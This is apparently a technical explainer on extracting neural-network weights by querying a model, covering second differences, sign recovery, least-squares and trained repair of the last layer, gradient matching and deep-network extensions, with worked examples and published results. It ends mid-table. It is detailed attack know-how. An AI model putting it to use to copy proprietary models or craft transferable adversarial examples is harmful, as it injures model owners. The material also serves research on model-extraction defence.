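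Chen and colleagues' method does not need the assumption. It compares gradients at evenly spaced points along the line, treats the differences as candidate neurons and combines the candidates by linear regression. They proved that it works in polynomial time for every network with one hidden layer. However, the proof guarantees only that the copy has a small average squared error on Gaussian random inputs, not that it is functionally equivalent.

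### Weight ratios from second differences

At a critical point x*, the attacker takes a small step of length c forward and backward along each input and computes a *second difference*:

Δⱼ = O(x* + c·eⱼ) + O(x* − c·eⱼ) − 2·O(x*)

Here eⱼ is the list with a 1 for input j and 0 for every other input. If the step is short enough, no other neuron switches. The output of each of those neurons then changes by equal and opposite amounts in the two directions, and these changes cancel. The neuron at its critical point turns on in only one direction, so its contribution remains:

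Δⱼ = c × (outgoing weight) × |incoming weight j|

The example network returns −5.5 at the critical point (1, 1, 0). With c = 0.1, the other queries give the following results.

| Direction | Output after a forward step | Output after a backward step | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | −5.1 | −5.3 | 0.6 |
| e₂ | −5.7 | −5.0 | 0.3 |
| e₃ | −5.7 | −5.3 | 0 |
| e₁ + e₂ | −5.6 | −5.1 | 0.3 |

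Dividing each of the first three second differences by 0.6 cancels the step length and the outgoing weight, which are the same in every direction. The incoming weights therefore have relative sizes 1, 0.5 and 0.

The step along e₁ + e₂ shows whether the first two weights have the same sign. If they did, their effects would add up to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The measured value is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the signs are opposite and the row is (1, −0.5, 0). The bias follows from the fact that the neuron's sum is zero at (1, 1, 0):

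1·1 − 0.5·1 + 0·0 + b = 0, so b = −0.5

The true row is (2, −1, 0) and the true bias is −1, twice the recovered values. A positive factor does not matter because the next layer can absorb it. A neuron's *signature* is its incoming weights, known only up to a nonzero multiple.

The attacker repeats this at the other critical point, (−2, 1, 0). The second differences are −0.2 along each input and −0.4 along both e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + e₃. All three weights therefore have the same size and sign, which gives the row (1, 1, 1) and a bias of 1.

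A gradient oracle would have revealed the relative signs directly, as in (6, −3, 0). An attacker who sees only outputs could imitate this by moving a short way off the boundary and measuring every slope there, but the steps used to measure the slopes would have to be much shorter than that move to avoid crossing back. Carlini and colleagues explain that stepping and measuring along the same direction allows steps that are orders of magnitude longer, which reduces rounding errors. This method requires extra queries along pairs of inputs.

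### Finding the active side

The attacker still doesn't know on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. The row (1, −0.5, 0) with bias −0.5 and the row (−1, 0.5, 0) with bias 0.5 describe the same boundary. Because ReLU(−s) = ReLU(s) − s for any sum s, swapping one version for the other changes the output only by a linear function, which cancels in every second difference. The attacker can't tell which version is correct from queries close to the critical point, since the other neurons could account for that linear function.

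*Sign recovery* therefore uses queries elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues look for an input z at which every hidden neuron's sum plus bias is zero. For each neuron i, they also look for a direction vᵢ that raises that neuron's recovered sum by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If  and B̂ are the recovered weights and biases and eᵢ now has one entry per hidden neuron, the attacker solves

Âz = −B̂ and Âvᵢ = eᵢ

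For neuron p in the example, z = (0, −1, 0) and v = (1, 0, −1) satisfy these equations. The output is 0.5 at z, 6.5 at z + v and 0.5 at z − v. Since the output changes only at z + v, neuron p is on in the direction in which the recovered sum increases, and the recovered sign is correct. If the output had changed only at z − v, the attacker would have reversed the signs of the row and bias. For neuron q, v = (0, 0, 1), and the output is −1.5 at z + v and 0.5 at z − v, so the recovered sign is correct too.

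Jagielski and colleagues write the equation for z as Az = 0, which must be a slip because it ignores the biases. In the example, the input (0, 0, 0) satisfies that equation, but q is already on at that input, with a sum of 1. The output changes in both directions, from −1.5 to −3.5 after a step of (0, 0, 1) and from −1.5 to 0.5 after a step of (0, 0, −1), so the test is inconclusive. They describe queries in which every neuron but one stays at zero, which fits only Az = −B.

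Carlini and colleagues don't need z because they start from the neuron's own critical point. From (1, 1, 0), where the output is −5.5, moving by v changes the output to 0.5, while moving by −v leaves it at −5.5. Although q is on, it doesn't affect the result because v leaves q's sum unchanged.

Both tests need a direction vᵢ for every neuron. Such directions exist only if the rows are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more hidden neurons than inputs. Wider and deeper networks require other methods to recover the signs.

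### Solving for the last layer

Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, the remaining unknowns appear in linear equations, as in logistic regression. For the example these are the outgoing weights w_p and w_q and the final bias b, and the queries from the sign tests are enough to find them:

b = 0.5

w_p + b = 6.5

w_q + b = −1.5

The solution is w_p = 6, w_q = −2 and b = 0.5, so the finished copy is

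6 ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.5

This is functionally equivalent to the victim. The only difference is that a factor of 2 has moved from p's incoming weights to its outgoing weight. In a real attack the answers contain rounding errors, so the attacker collects more equations than unknowns and uses *least squares*, which finds the values that minimize the total squared error. Jagielski and colleagues reuse the critical points for this step, so it needs no new queries. A network with several classes has a separate set of outgoing weights for each logit, and the attacker solves for each set the same way.

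### What the attack requires and costs

Jagielski and colleagues assume that the oracle returns logits as 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. The method needs this precision because second differences subtract nearly equal outputs, so most of the leading digits cancel and the answer depends on the later ones. The attacker must also be able to submit any list of real numbers, because critical points on a random line do not look like photographs. Finally, the method relies on the network having only one hidden layer, so that every critical point belongs to a neuron whose inputs the attacker controls directly.

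Measuring the weights accounts for most of the queries. Each weight needs two queries along its own input and usually two more along a pair of inputs, so measuring them all takes on the order of dh queries. Finding the critical points adds on the order of h log h queries, and determining the signs adds three per neuron. The search for critical points takes fewer queries than in the method of Milli and colleagues because it estimates only the slope along the line, which takes two queries, instead of a full gradient, which takes about d. Since the network has about dh weights, Jagielski and colleagues conclude that no attack of this kind can improve on their query count by more than a constant factor.

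### Results on digits and photographs

The researchers tested the attack on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so the networks had 784 inputs. The table gives the average over five attacks for each network size, with fidelity measured on the 10,000 test pictures.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Fidelity |
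|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 16 | 94.3% | 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 32 | 95.6% | 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 64 | 97.2% | 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 97.7% | 1.2 million (2^20.2) | 99.98% |

The number of queries stays at about 12 per parameter as the networks grow, in line with the theory. The copies also reproduce the victims' mistakes. The largest victim misclassified about 230 test pictures, and its copies classified only two test pictures differently from it, so they must have repeated about 99% of its mistakes.

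This is even clearer on CIFAR-10, where networks with a single hidden layer perform badly. A victim with 196,000 parameters classified only 40.3% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Copies of networks of that size or smaller classified every test picture as their victims did, so the copy of this victim repeated all of its nearly 6,000 mistakes. The difficulty of the task makes no difference because the attack never uses the training data.

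Agreement on test pictures is weaker than functional equivalence. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues ran the same attack on digit networks with a single output and compared the copies with the originals on a billion sampled inputs. They also tested their own attack, which finds the weights in much the same way but then refines them.

| Hidden neurons | Attack | Queries | Largest output error | Largest weight error |
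|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 9.2 | 0.31 |
| 32 | Carlini and colleagues | 600,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000008 |
| 128 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 28 | 0.29 |
| 128 | Carlini and colleagues | 3 million | 0.00000001 | 0.000000001 |

Jagielski and colleagues report an average error of 0.0000009 in the first weight matrix of a comparable network. The two findings can both be true if nearly all the weights are accurate and a few are badly wrong.

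### Where the errors come from

Jagielski and colleagues traced the loss of fidelity to such weights. Their procedure estimated a gradient incorrectly about once in 10,000 times, and each error made one weight wrong. A network with 128 hidden neurons has about 100,000 weights in its first layer, so an attacker should expect roughly ten wrong weights.

One wrong weight would do little damage by itself, but it also makes the neuron's bias wrong, because the attacker computes the bias from the weights. If the second difference along e₂ in the example had come out as 0.4 instead of 0.3, with the signs still right, the row would be (1, −0.667, 0) and the bias would be −0.333 instead of −0.5. At the input (1, 0, 0), the second weight has no effect because x₂ is zero, but the wrong bias makes the neuron's sum 0.667 instead of 0.5. With an outgoing weight of 6, the output is too high by 1.

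The same thing can happen with MNIST digits. Their corner pixels are nearly always blank, so a wrong weight on one of them would hardly matter on its own. But the critical point lies on a random line and generally has a nonzero value at that pixel, so the wrong weight also makes the bias wrong, by the weight's error times that value. The bias error affects the neuron's sum for every picture. Least squares then fits the last layer to the faulty hidden layer, which spreads the error further.

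The damage can be much greater than average. Jagielski and colleagues also mention a copy with 128 hidden neurons that agreed with its victim on only 80% of inputs. This copy cannot have been one of the five that averaged 99.98%, because a single result of 80% would have lowered that average to 96% or less.

The paper does not explain the individual failures, but a poorly chosen step length can cause errors. If the step is too long, another neuron may switch, and the second difference then mixes the weights of both. If it is too short, rounding error obscures the second difference. Larger networks have a narrower range of usable step lengths because their boundaries lie closer together. In the analysis by Milli and colleagues, the spacing an attacker can count on is inversely proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons could require steps an eighth as long.

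The precision of the outputs limits how short a step can be. Near −5.5, neighboring 64-bit numbers are about 10⁻¹⁵ apart, 32-bit numbers are 0.0000005 apart, and 16-bit numbers are 0.004 apart. With a step of 0.001, the second difference along e₂ in the example is 0.003, which is easy to measure with 64 bits and still usable with 32, but smaller than the gap between 16-bit numbers.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the errors by measuring the position of each boundary instead of relying only on the change in slope. The attacker uses the approximate weights to compute many widely spaced points where the neuron should switch. A short search near each point finds the exact crossing, and the attacker then solves for the weights that make the neuron's sum zero at all of these crossings. A small error in one crossing affects the computed weights less when the crossings are far apart. This reduced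 the relative error in the weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better. Some searches find the wrong neuron's boundary, so the attacker uses a fitting method that tolerates outliers and keeps the old weights if the new fit fails.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, get more information from each answer by using all the logits at once. When a neuron switches, the slopes of every logit jump by a multiple of that neuron's incoming weights. If p in the example also fed a second logit with an outgoing weight of 1, the jumps would be (6, −3, 0) and (2, −1, 0), which both give the signature (1, −0.5, 0). Rounding disturbs each jump differently, so they fit a single signature to all of them. This made the recovered weights more accurate, especially with 32-bit outputs, and it requires no extra queries because the oracle already returns every logit. They also tried longer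 steps, but at low precision these sometimes crossed another boundary unnoticed and made the estimates worse.

These methods still need many accurate digits, so some attacks also use training. For 16-bit models, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) finds the boundaries by fitting a wider network to the model's outputs instead of taking tiny steps. Jagielski and colleagues kept the weights they had computed and used training to correct the biases.

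## How does training correct the errors of direct weight recovery?

Training can correct most of the error caused by a few misread weights, provided the attacker holds the recovered weights fixed and trains only the other parameters. With this method, Jagielski and colleagues obtained copies of digit classifiers with up to 100,000 parameters that agreed with their victims on every test picture. The copies are still not functionally equivalent to the victims, because the misread weights stay wrong. The same paper tries a second combination, in which training sets all the weights, using the victim's gradients as a guide.

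### Freezing the weights and training the rest

Direct recovery misreads about one first-layer weight in 10,000, which also spoils that neuron's bias and the last layer. Nearly all of the first-layer weights are still right, so Jagielski and colleagues keep them and replace the least-squares step with training. They minimize the average, over the training inputs x, of

‖O(x) − W₁ReLU(Âx + B̂ + W₀) + W₂‖

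Here O(x) is the list of the victim's logits, and Â and B̂ are the recovered weights and biases of the first layer, which stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts W₀, a correction to those biases; W₁, the outgoing weights; and W₂, the output biases. The double bars denote the length of the vector of differences, which has one entry per class.

The formula, as printed, has W₂ outside the subtraction. The copy's output is W₁ReLU(Âx + B̂ + W₀) + W₂, so the loss should subtract all of it:

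‖O(x) − (W₁ReLU(Âx + B̂ + W₀) + W₂)‖

The slip is harmless, because training on the printed version would produce the same output biases with opposite signs. The paper also calls W₀ "a single trainable parameter", which presumably means one list with an entry for each neuron, since a single number could not correct neurons whose biases are wrong by different amounts.

Least squares cannot find the corrections because the equations are no longer linear. The corrections are inside the ReLU, so changing a neuron's bias changes which inputs turn the neuron on. The effect of this change on the output also depends on the neuron's outgoing weight, which is unknown too.

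### Why training works here but not from scratch

Jagielski and colleagues argue that learning alone leaves too many free variables for functionally equivalent extraction, and that fixing most of them makes the rest learnable. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 classes has 101,770 parameters, of which 784 × 128 = 100,352 are first-layer weights. Freezing those weights leaves 128 hidden biases, 1,280 outgoing weights and 10 output biases to train, which is 1,418 values, or 1.4% of the total.

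The number of unknowns is only part of the explanation. Getting gradient descent to find the solution is harder than collecting enough equations. Each query returns ten logits, so about 10,200 queries supply as many equations as the full network has parameters, and the direct attack makes more than a million queries. But from a random start, no neuron in the copy corresponds to any particular neuron in the victim, and training can settle on a poor compromise, as it did for the copies trained by Stanton and colleagues.

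With the first-layer weights fixed, each neuron in the copy already corresponds to one in the victim. If the biases were also correct, fitting the last layer would be an ordinary least-squares problem, with no poor local minima for training to get stuck in. Only the bias corrections complicate this, and most of them should be close to zero, because at one misread weight in 10,000, about 118 of the 128 neurons have no misread weights. The hybrid attack therefore starts much closer to the victim's finished weights than even those copies by Stanton and colleagues that reached nearly 100% agreement.

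Direct recovery also supplies weights that training on pictures cannot find. If a corner pixel is blank in every picture, its weights don't affect any answer, so the training loss is the same whatever their values. The direct attack measures these weights at critical points where the pixel is not blank. Biswas and colleagues extend the idea to deeper networks by keeping recovered weight directions during later training.

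### What a shifted bias can and cannot repair

The small network used to explain direct recovery shows where the repair works. Its output is

O(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.5

For the first neuron, p, an error-free attack at the critical point (1, 1, 0) finds the row (1, −0.5, 0), a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 6. Suppose the attacker misreads the row as (1, −0.4, 0). The neuron's sum must be zero at the critical point, so 1 − 0.4 + b = 0, which gives a bias b of −0.6 instead of −0.5.

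Adding 0.1 restores the true bias. The table compares the outputs before and after this correction when the rest of the copy is correct.

| Input | Victim | Copy with misread row | Copy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| (2, 1, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| (3, 2, 0) | −2.5 | −1.9 | −1.3 |

The shift corrects the output for every input with x₂ = 0, where the misread weight has no effect and only the bias was wrong. At x₂ = 1, the two errors used to cancel, so the shift introduces an error of 0.6. At x₂ = 2, it doubles the existing error. The shift therefore helps if x₂ is usually zero, as with a pixel near the edge of a digit.

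Gradient descent finds the shift from the victim's outputs. At (1, 0, 0), the copy's output is 0.6 too low. If the loss is the squared error, its slope with respect to p's shift is −2 × 0.6 × 6 = −7.2, so gradient descent increases the shift. With a step size of 0.01 and the other parameters held fixed, the shift rises from 0 to 0.072, then to 0.092 and 0.098, approaching 0.1. In the actual attack, the last layer and the other shifts change at the same time, and the attacker needs many different inputs to tell their effects apart.

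The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If the attacker reads the weight on input j too high by m at a critical point x*, the neuron's sum is wrong at an input x by

m(xⱼ − x*ⱼ)

The bias error, −m·x*ⱼ, is the same for every input, so a shift can cancel it. The term m·xⱼ varies with the input, so a shift can cancel only its average. The neuron's sum remains wrong by m times the difference between the pixel's value and that average. This remaining error is zero for a pixel that is always blank, but not for one that is dark in some digits and light in others.

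The bias error can be much larger than the part of the error that remains. Milli and colleagues' analysis of networks without biases implies that about 6% of neurons, or about eight in a layer of 128, have their critical point beyond t = ±10 on the random line u + tv. The coordinates of these points are typically around 10 in size, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.01 in one weight then makes the bias wrong by about 0.1, but on a real picture the weight error alone changes the neuron's sum by at most 0.01.

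Training cannot add a neuron that the search for critical points missed. It also generally cannot correct a row with the wrong sign, because the row stays fixed and making the outgoing weight negative turns ReLU(−s) into −ReLU(−s), not ReLU(s).

An attacker who wants the weights themselves to be right can use the refinement of Carlini and colleagues, which solves equations from additional critical points instead of training. In the example, p also switches at (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1). If the row is (1, a, c) and the bias is b, the three critical points give

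1 + a + b = 0

0.5 + b = 0

0.5 + c + b = 0

The solution is b = −0.5, a = −0.5 and c = 0, which corrects both the misread weight and the bias for every input.

### Results on digit networks

Jagielski and colleagues tested this correction on larger networks than they had attacked with direct recovery alone. All the networks below classify MNIST digits. The direct-recovery column gives fidelity before training, where they report it.

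| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Direct recovery | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 64 | 97.2% | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 97.7% | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 256 | 98.0% | 2.4 million | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 512 | 98.3% | 4.8 million (2^22.2) | – | 99.31% |

At 100,000 parameters, the improvement is two test pictures in 10,000. Training probably helps the two larger networks more, but the table has no direct-recovery figures for them, so we can't tell by how much. The query counts at 50,000 and 100,000 parameters are the same with and without training, so either training needed few new queries or the paper doesn't count them.

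The copy of the largest network disagrees with its victim on 69 test pictures, a small share of the test set but a large number compared with the victim's roughly 170 mistakes. If all 69 disagreements fell on those mistakes, the copy would repeat only about 59% of them. The copy of the 200,000-parameter network repeats at least 97% of its victim's mistakes.

Having more weights does not fully explain the drop, because at a constant rate of one misread weight in 10,000, about 7.5% of the neurons would have at least one wrong weight, whatever the size of the layer. The attack may misread weights more often in larger networks, where a suitable step length is harder to find. Training may also end further from the best solution when it has 5,642 values to adjust instead of 1,418. The published results don't separate these causes.

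The paper's text reports a much larger gain for the worst case under direct recovery, a copy of a 128-neuron network whose fidelity rose from 80% to 99.75% with training. This is hard to reconcile with the tables, in which copies of 128-neuron digit networks average 99.98% before repair and 100% after it. The repaired copy would be less faithful than the average unrepaired one. The 99.98% figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because Jagielski and colleagues gave it again in their 2020 conference talk.

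The sentence may refer to a CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so a network with 128 hidden neurons has about 393,000 parameters, and the researchers did train a victim network of that size. But the sentence does not name the dataset, and the 80% could also come from a separate run on digits. It is best read as a single case in which training rescued a badly damaged copy, not as evidence that a 20-point gain is typical.

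Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they applied the learned repair before measuring this attack's largest weight error, 0.29. If the error was in a first-layer weight, the repair could not have removed it, because the repair doesn't change those weights.

### Adversarial examples from the repaired copies

Jagielski and colleagues also used the repaired copies to build adversarial examples. They used projected gradient descent with 20 small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the copy's loss, then trims any change that exceeds a set limit. For digits, the limit was 0.1 per pixel, a tenth of the range from black to white. At all four network sizes, 100% of the examples transferred to the victim.

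The paper attributes the 100% transfer rate of adversarial examples to functionally equivalent extraction, apart from rounding errors. The rate is weak evidence for equivalence, because adversarial examples can also transfer from inexact copies. It was 100% even for the largest network, where the copy and the victim disagreed on 69 ordinary test pictures. Xiao and colleagues found that 99% of adversarial examples transferred from a trained clothing classifier whose fidelity was only 96.50%.

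### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The other combination in the 2020 paper is *gradient matching*, which Milli and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each query returns the victim's gradient along with its prediction, and the attacker trains an ordinary surrogate to match both, without fixing any weights or solving equations. The gradients guide the surrogate's training better than predictions alone, whereas the bias repair removes errors from weights that are already mostly known.

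If S is the surrogate, the loss is

Σᵢ H(O(xᵢ), S(xᵢ)) + α‖∇O(xᵢ) − ∇S(xᵢ)‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. The second, weighted by α, is the squared difference between the gradients with respect to the input. To train on this term, the attacker differentiates the surrogate twice, first with respect to its input to get the gradient, then with respect to its weights to find how changing them would alter that gradient.

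In the example, the misread copy and the victim both return −1.5 at (2, 1, 0), so a loss based only on outputs would be zero there. The second term detects the error because it compares gradients. The victim's gradient at that point is (4, −5, −2) and the copy's is (4, −4.4, −2), and the squared difference of 0.36 comes entirely from the misread weight. But gradients contain little information about biases. If only p's bias were wrong, the gradients would agree wherever the same neurons were on, so the loss also needs the output term.

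For logistic regression, one query that returns both the probability and its gradient is enough to recover the model. The earlier example with weights (2, −1) and bias 1 returns p = 73.11% at (0, 0). The gradient of p there is p(1 − p) times the weights, or about (0.393, −0.197). Dividing it by p(1 − p) = 0.1966 gives the weights, and the log-odds of p give the bias. Without gradients, the attack on this model took three queries.

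Milli and colleagues tested gradient matching on larger models and measured the surrogate's accuracy, but not its fidelity. The table shows their results for two convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filter across the whole picture. The last column gives the number of ordinary queries an attacker would need to estimate the same gradients by changing one input value at a time.

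| Victim's data | Query inputs | With gradients | Without gradients | Ordinary queries to estimate the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 95% after 10 queries | 95% after 1,000 | 7,850 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | Victim's accuracy after 100 | Victim's accuracy after 10,000 | 307,300 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 84% after 10 | 71% after 10,000 | 7,850 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 50% after 10 | 11% after 10,000 | 30,730 |

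With real pictures, gradients cut the number of queries a hundredfold, but only if the service supplies them. An attacker who had to estimate them would need about 8 times as many queries for MNIST, and 31 times as many for CIFAR-10, as one who ignored gradients. With random noise as input, estimating gradients on MNIST might take fewer queries than the attack without gradients and give higher accuracy, provided the outputs had enough digits for accurate estimates.

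The advantage was smaller for deeper networks. For two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about ten. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate copied a VGG11 victim. Milli and colleagues found that blurring the gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages them over many slightly altered versions of the input, did practically nothing to protect the victim.

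In preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues found that gradient matching raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%, which removes 30% of the disagreements. They give no query counts or architectures for this test, and they left larger models and attacks without gradient access to future work. The starting figure of 95% is higher than the ceiling of about 93.4% that the same paper gives for learning-based attacks on Fashion-MNIST, so their results already suggested that the ceiling depended on the set-up.

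In practice, the gradients would come from services that explain their predictions. *SoK* calls these explanations a "high-bandwidth learning primitive" because each one contains far more numbers than a prediction. It lists an attack that trains the copy on both predictions and explanations, with gains of up to 1.53 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) also uses each picture's gradient to guide the copy, and averages the gradient over neighboring pixels to reduce erratic values.

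Attackers can also use gradients to choose better queries. *MEGEX* (2021) builds on DFME, an attack in which one network generates the inputs and another learns from the victim's answers. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the victim's output changes with the input. DFME estimates this with extra queries, while *MEGEX* reads it from the victim's explanation. *MEGEX* still trains the copy on predictions alone. According to *SoK*, *MEGEX* reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a rerun of DFME.

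## How is direct recovery extended to deep networks and to label-only access?

Attackers can now compute the weights of networks with up to eight hidden layers when the oracle returns logits, and up to six when it returns only labels. The networks tested were narrow, with 8 or 16 neurons per layer. On wider deep networks, the published attacks recover only some layers or only the signs, and they often take part of the answer from the victim's own weights.

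### Why the second layer is harder than the first

In a deep network, a search along a random line finds critical points from all the layers, and a single jump in slope does not show which layer caused it. But the boundary where a neuron switches on or off differs in shape between layers. It is flat for a first-layer neuron, while for a deeper neuron it bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

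An inner neuron's inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, which are never negative. If a neuron in that layer is off, it keeps outputting zero when the attacker changes the network's input slightly. The attacker can vary the remaining outputs only in combinations that the earlier layers allow, and has to know those layers to work out the combinations. Recovery therefore starts at the first layer and moves inward, and errors in each layer carry over to the next.

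### One layer at a time

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov set out the procedure in 2020, and later attacks keep its outline. Suppose the attacker has already recovered a first layer with four neurons, a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂), c = ReLU(x₃) and d = ReLU(x₄), and is looking for this neuron in the second layer:

s = ReLU(2a − b + 3c − 4d − 1)

The search finds two of its critical points.

| Critical point | First-layer neurons on | Jump in slope |
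|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 1, −1) | a, b, c | (10, −5, 15, 0) |
| (3, 1, −1, 1) | a, b, d | (6, −3, 0, −12) |

The first jump is 5 times the weights of s and the second is 3 times, because the effect of s on the output depends on which later neurons are on. Each jump has a zero where a first-layer neuron is off, so it gives only a *partial signature*. The first two entries have the ratio −2 in both rows, which suggests that both points belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the second row by 5/3 and using it to fill in the missing entry of the first gives the full signature, (10, −5, 15, −20). The sum must be zero at the first critical point, so 10·1 − 5·4 + 15·1 + β = 0 and the bias β is −5. The signature and the bias are both 5 times the true values.

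Each first-layer neuron in this example reads a single input, so the jump shows the weights directly. In general, the attacker takes small steps in many directions Δ and uses the recovered layers to compute how each step changes the previous layer's outputs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, write the second difference at a critical point of a neuron with weights w as

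(unknown constant) × |w·ΓΔ|

where Γ is the matrix by which the recovered layers multiply the input near that point. Steps along the sum of two directions settle the relative signs, as in the first layer, and linear equations then give w.

If a weight is still missing after merging, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary into a region where the previous-layer neuron connected by that weight is on. Once the signatures are complete, the attacker finds their signs, adds the layer to the known part of the network and starts on the next one. The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can solve for it using the answers already collected.

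The deepest network in the 2020 paper had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and 1,110 weights. The attack took about 230,000 queries. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) points out that such test networks had been trained on random data, not a standard benchmark.

### From exhaustive search to the neuron wiggle

The sign test for a single hidden layer changes one neuron's sum while leaving the others unchanged, which is rarely possible in deeper layers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore tried every combination of signs in a layer. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, from 1,024 for ten neurons to about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

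Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this exponential search in 2024 with two methods. One solves a system of linear equations. At an ordinary input, each neuron in the layer has one unknown, the effect on the output of raising its recovered sum. This effect is zero if the neuron is off. Each small step from the input gives one equation, because the attacker can compute the changes in the recovered sums and measure the change in the output. The solution shows which neurons are off, and a neuron that is off although its recovered sum is positive must have the wrong sign. The method needs as many independent steps as there are unknowns, so it usually works only in the first layer.

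The other method, the *neuron wiggle*, starts from a critical point of one neuron. The attacker chooses the small step that changes this neuron's sum the most, takes it forward and backward, and compares how much the output changes. The output should change more on the active side, because the neuron adds its own effect there.

Other active neurons can reverse the result. Suppose the target's effect is 3 and the others together contribute 1 in the forward direction. The output changes by 4 on the active side and by −1 on the other, so the attacker correctly picks the side with the larger change. If the others contribute −4, the changes are −1 and 4, and the attacker picks the wrong side. This cannot happen if the target's effect is more than twice that of the others, but the attacker cannot measure the two separately. The attack therefore repeats the test at many critical points and takes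 a majority vote.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters, and found the signs of all but ten neurons. They assumed that the attacker already had every signature.

### Signatures become the bottleneck

Foerster and colleagues combined the attack's two steps, recovering signatures and finding signs, in one program. Finding signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time for larger networks, so recovering signatures had become the slow part. The program extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes.

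They also found that more votes do not always make the wiggle more accurate. Confidence, the share of votes that agree with the majority, settled after about ten critical points. It was usually above 75% for neurons with the right sign and averaged 64% for those with the wrong sign. Difficult neurons had weights close to those of others in the same layer, so a step that moved one moved its neighbors too. When they shifted such a neuron even closer to its neighbors, the vote settled on the wrong sign with high confidence. For uncertain neurons, they went back to trying every combination of signs.

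On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, their attack could not get past the third layer. Even with error-free copies of the first three layers, it had found only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth after 36 hours.

Liu and colleagues identified two reasons why signature recovery fails at this depth. One is that the equations at a critical point may not determine the weights. If only two neurons in the first layer are on, the values in later layers can vary in only two independent ways. If three second-layer neurons are also on, the attacker has only two equations for the three weights connecting them to a third-layer neuron. The problem grows with depth because one nearly inactive layer is enough to cause it. If each earlier layer had an 80% chance of having enough neurons on, all three layers before the fourth would have enough about 51% of the time, and all seven before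 the eighth only 21%. In one eight-layer MNIST network, the original method could solve for a unique signature at only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points.

The attacker can resolve the ambiguity by combining critical points that are ambiguous on their own. Take a neuron with weights (2, −1, 3). At one critical point, the attacker can change the first two inputs only together and learns that w₃ = 3(w₁ + w₂). At another, the attacker can change the last two inputs only together and learns that w₁ = w₂ + w₃. With w₃ set to 3, the first point gives w₁ + w₂ = 1 and the second gives w₁ − w₂ = 3, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

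However, two points from different neurons would also nearly always have given a solution, because there are only just as many equations as unknowns. Liu and colleagues therefore combine two points only when there are more equations than unknowns, since a solution is then unlikely to be a coincidence. This made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable in the same network.

The other reason is that neurons from deeper layers can be mistaken for neurons in the target layer. The 2020 attack assigned a signature to the target layer if more than two critical points yielded it. But a deeper neuron also yields consistent signatures at points where the layers in between have the same on/off pattern, because those layers then act as one fixed matrix. To detect such neurons, Liu and colleagues predict about 100 places where the boundary should continue if a neuron is in the target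 layer, and query the victim there. If the boundary has bent at a neuron the attacker has not yet recovered, the point belongs to a deeper layer. Some deeper points pass this test, so Liu and colleagues also discard signatures that few points support or that often match points already known to be deeper.

Wide layers make such coincidences rare. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 189 signatures were supported by more than two points, and only three of them came from another layer. But comparing the points with one another takes much longer in networks this wide.

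### Eight layers from end to end

Liu and colleagues also replaced the exhaustive search used to resolve uncertain signs. They look for an input at which the wiggle shows with high confidence that several neurons are off. Those neurons' unknowns in the system of equations are then zero, and the remaining equations can determine the other signs. On the CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, and the combined method got none. As in the earlier test, the researchers supplied the signatures.

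They then ran the whole attack on three networks with eight hidden layers, using only the victim's outputs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the copy depends only on weights that the attack recovered.

| Victim | Neurons per layer | Layers recovered | Coverage | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | All | 73.5% | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| MNIST | 8 | All | 74.8% | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
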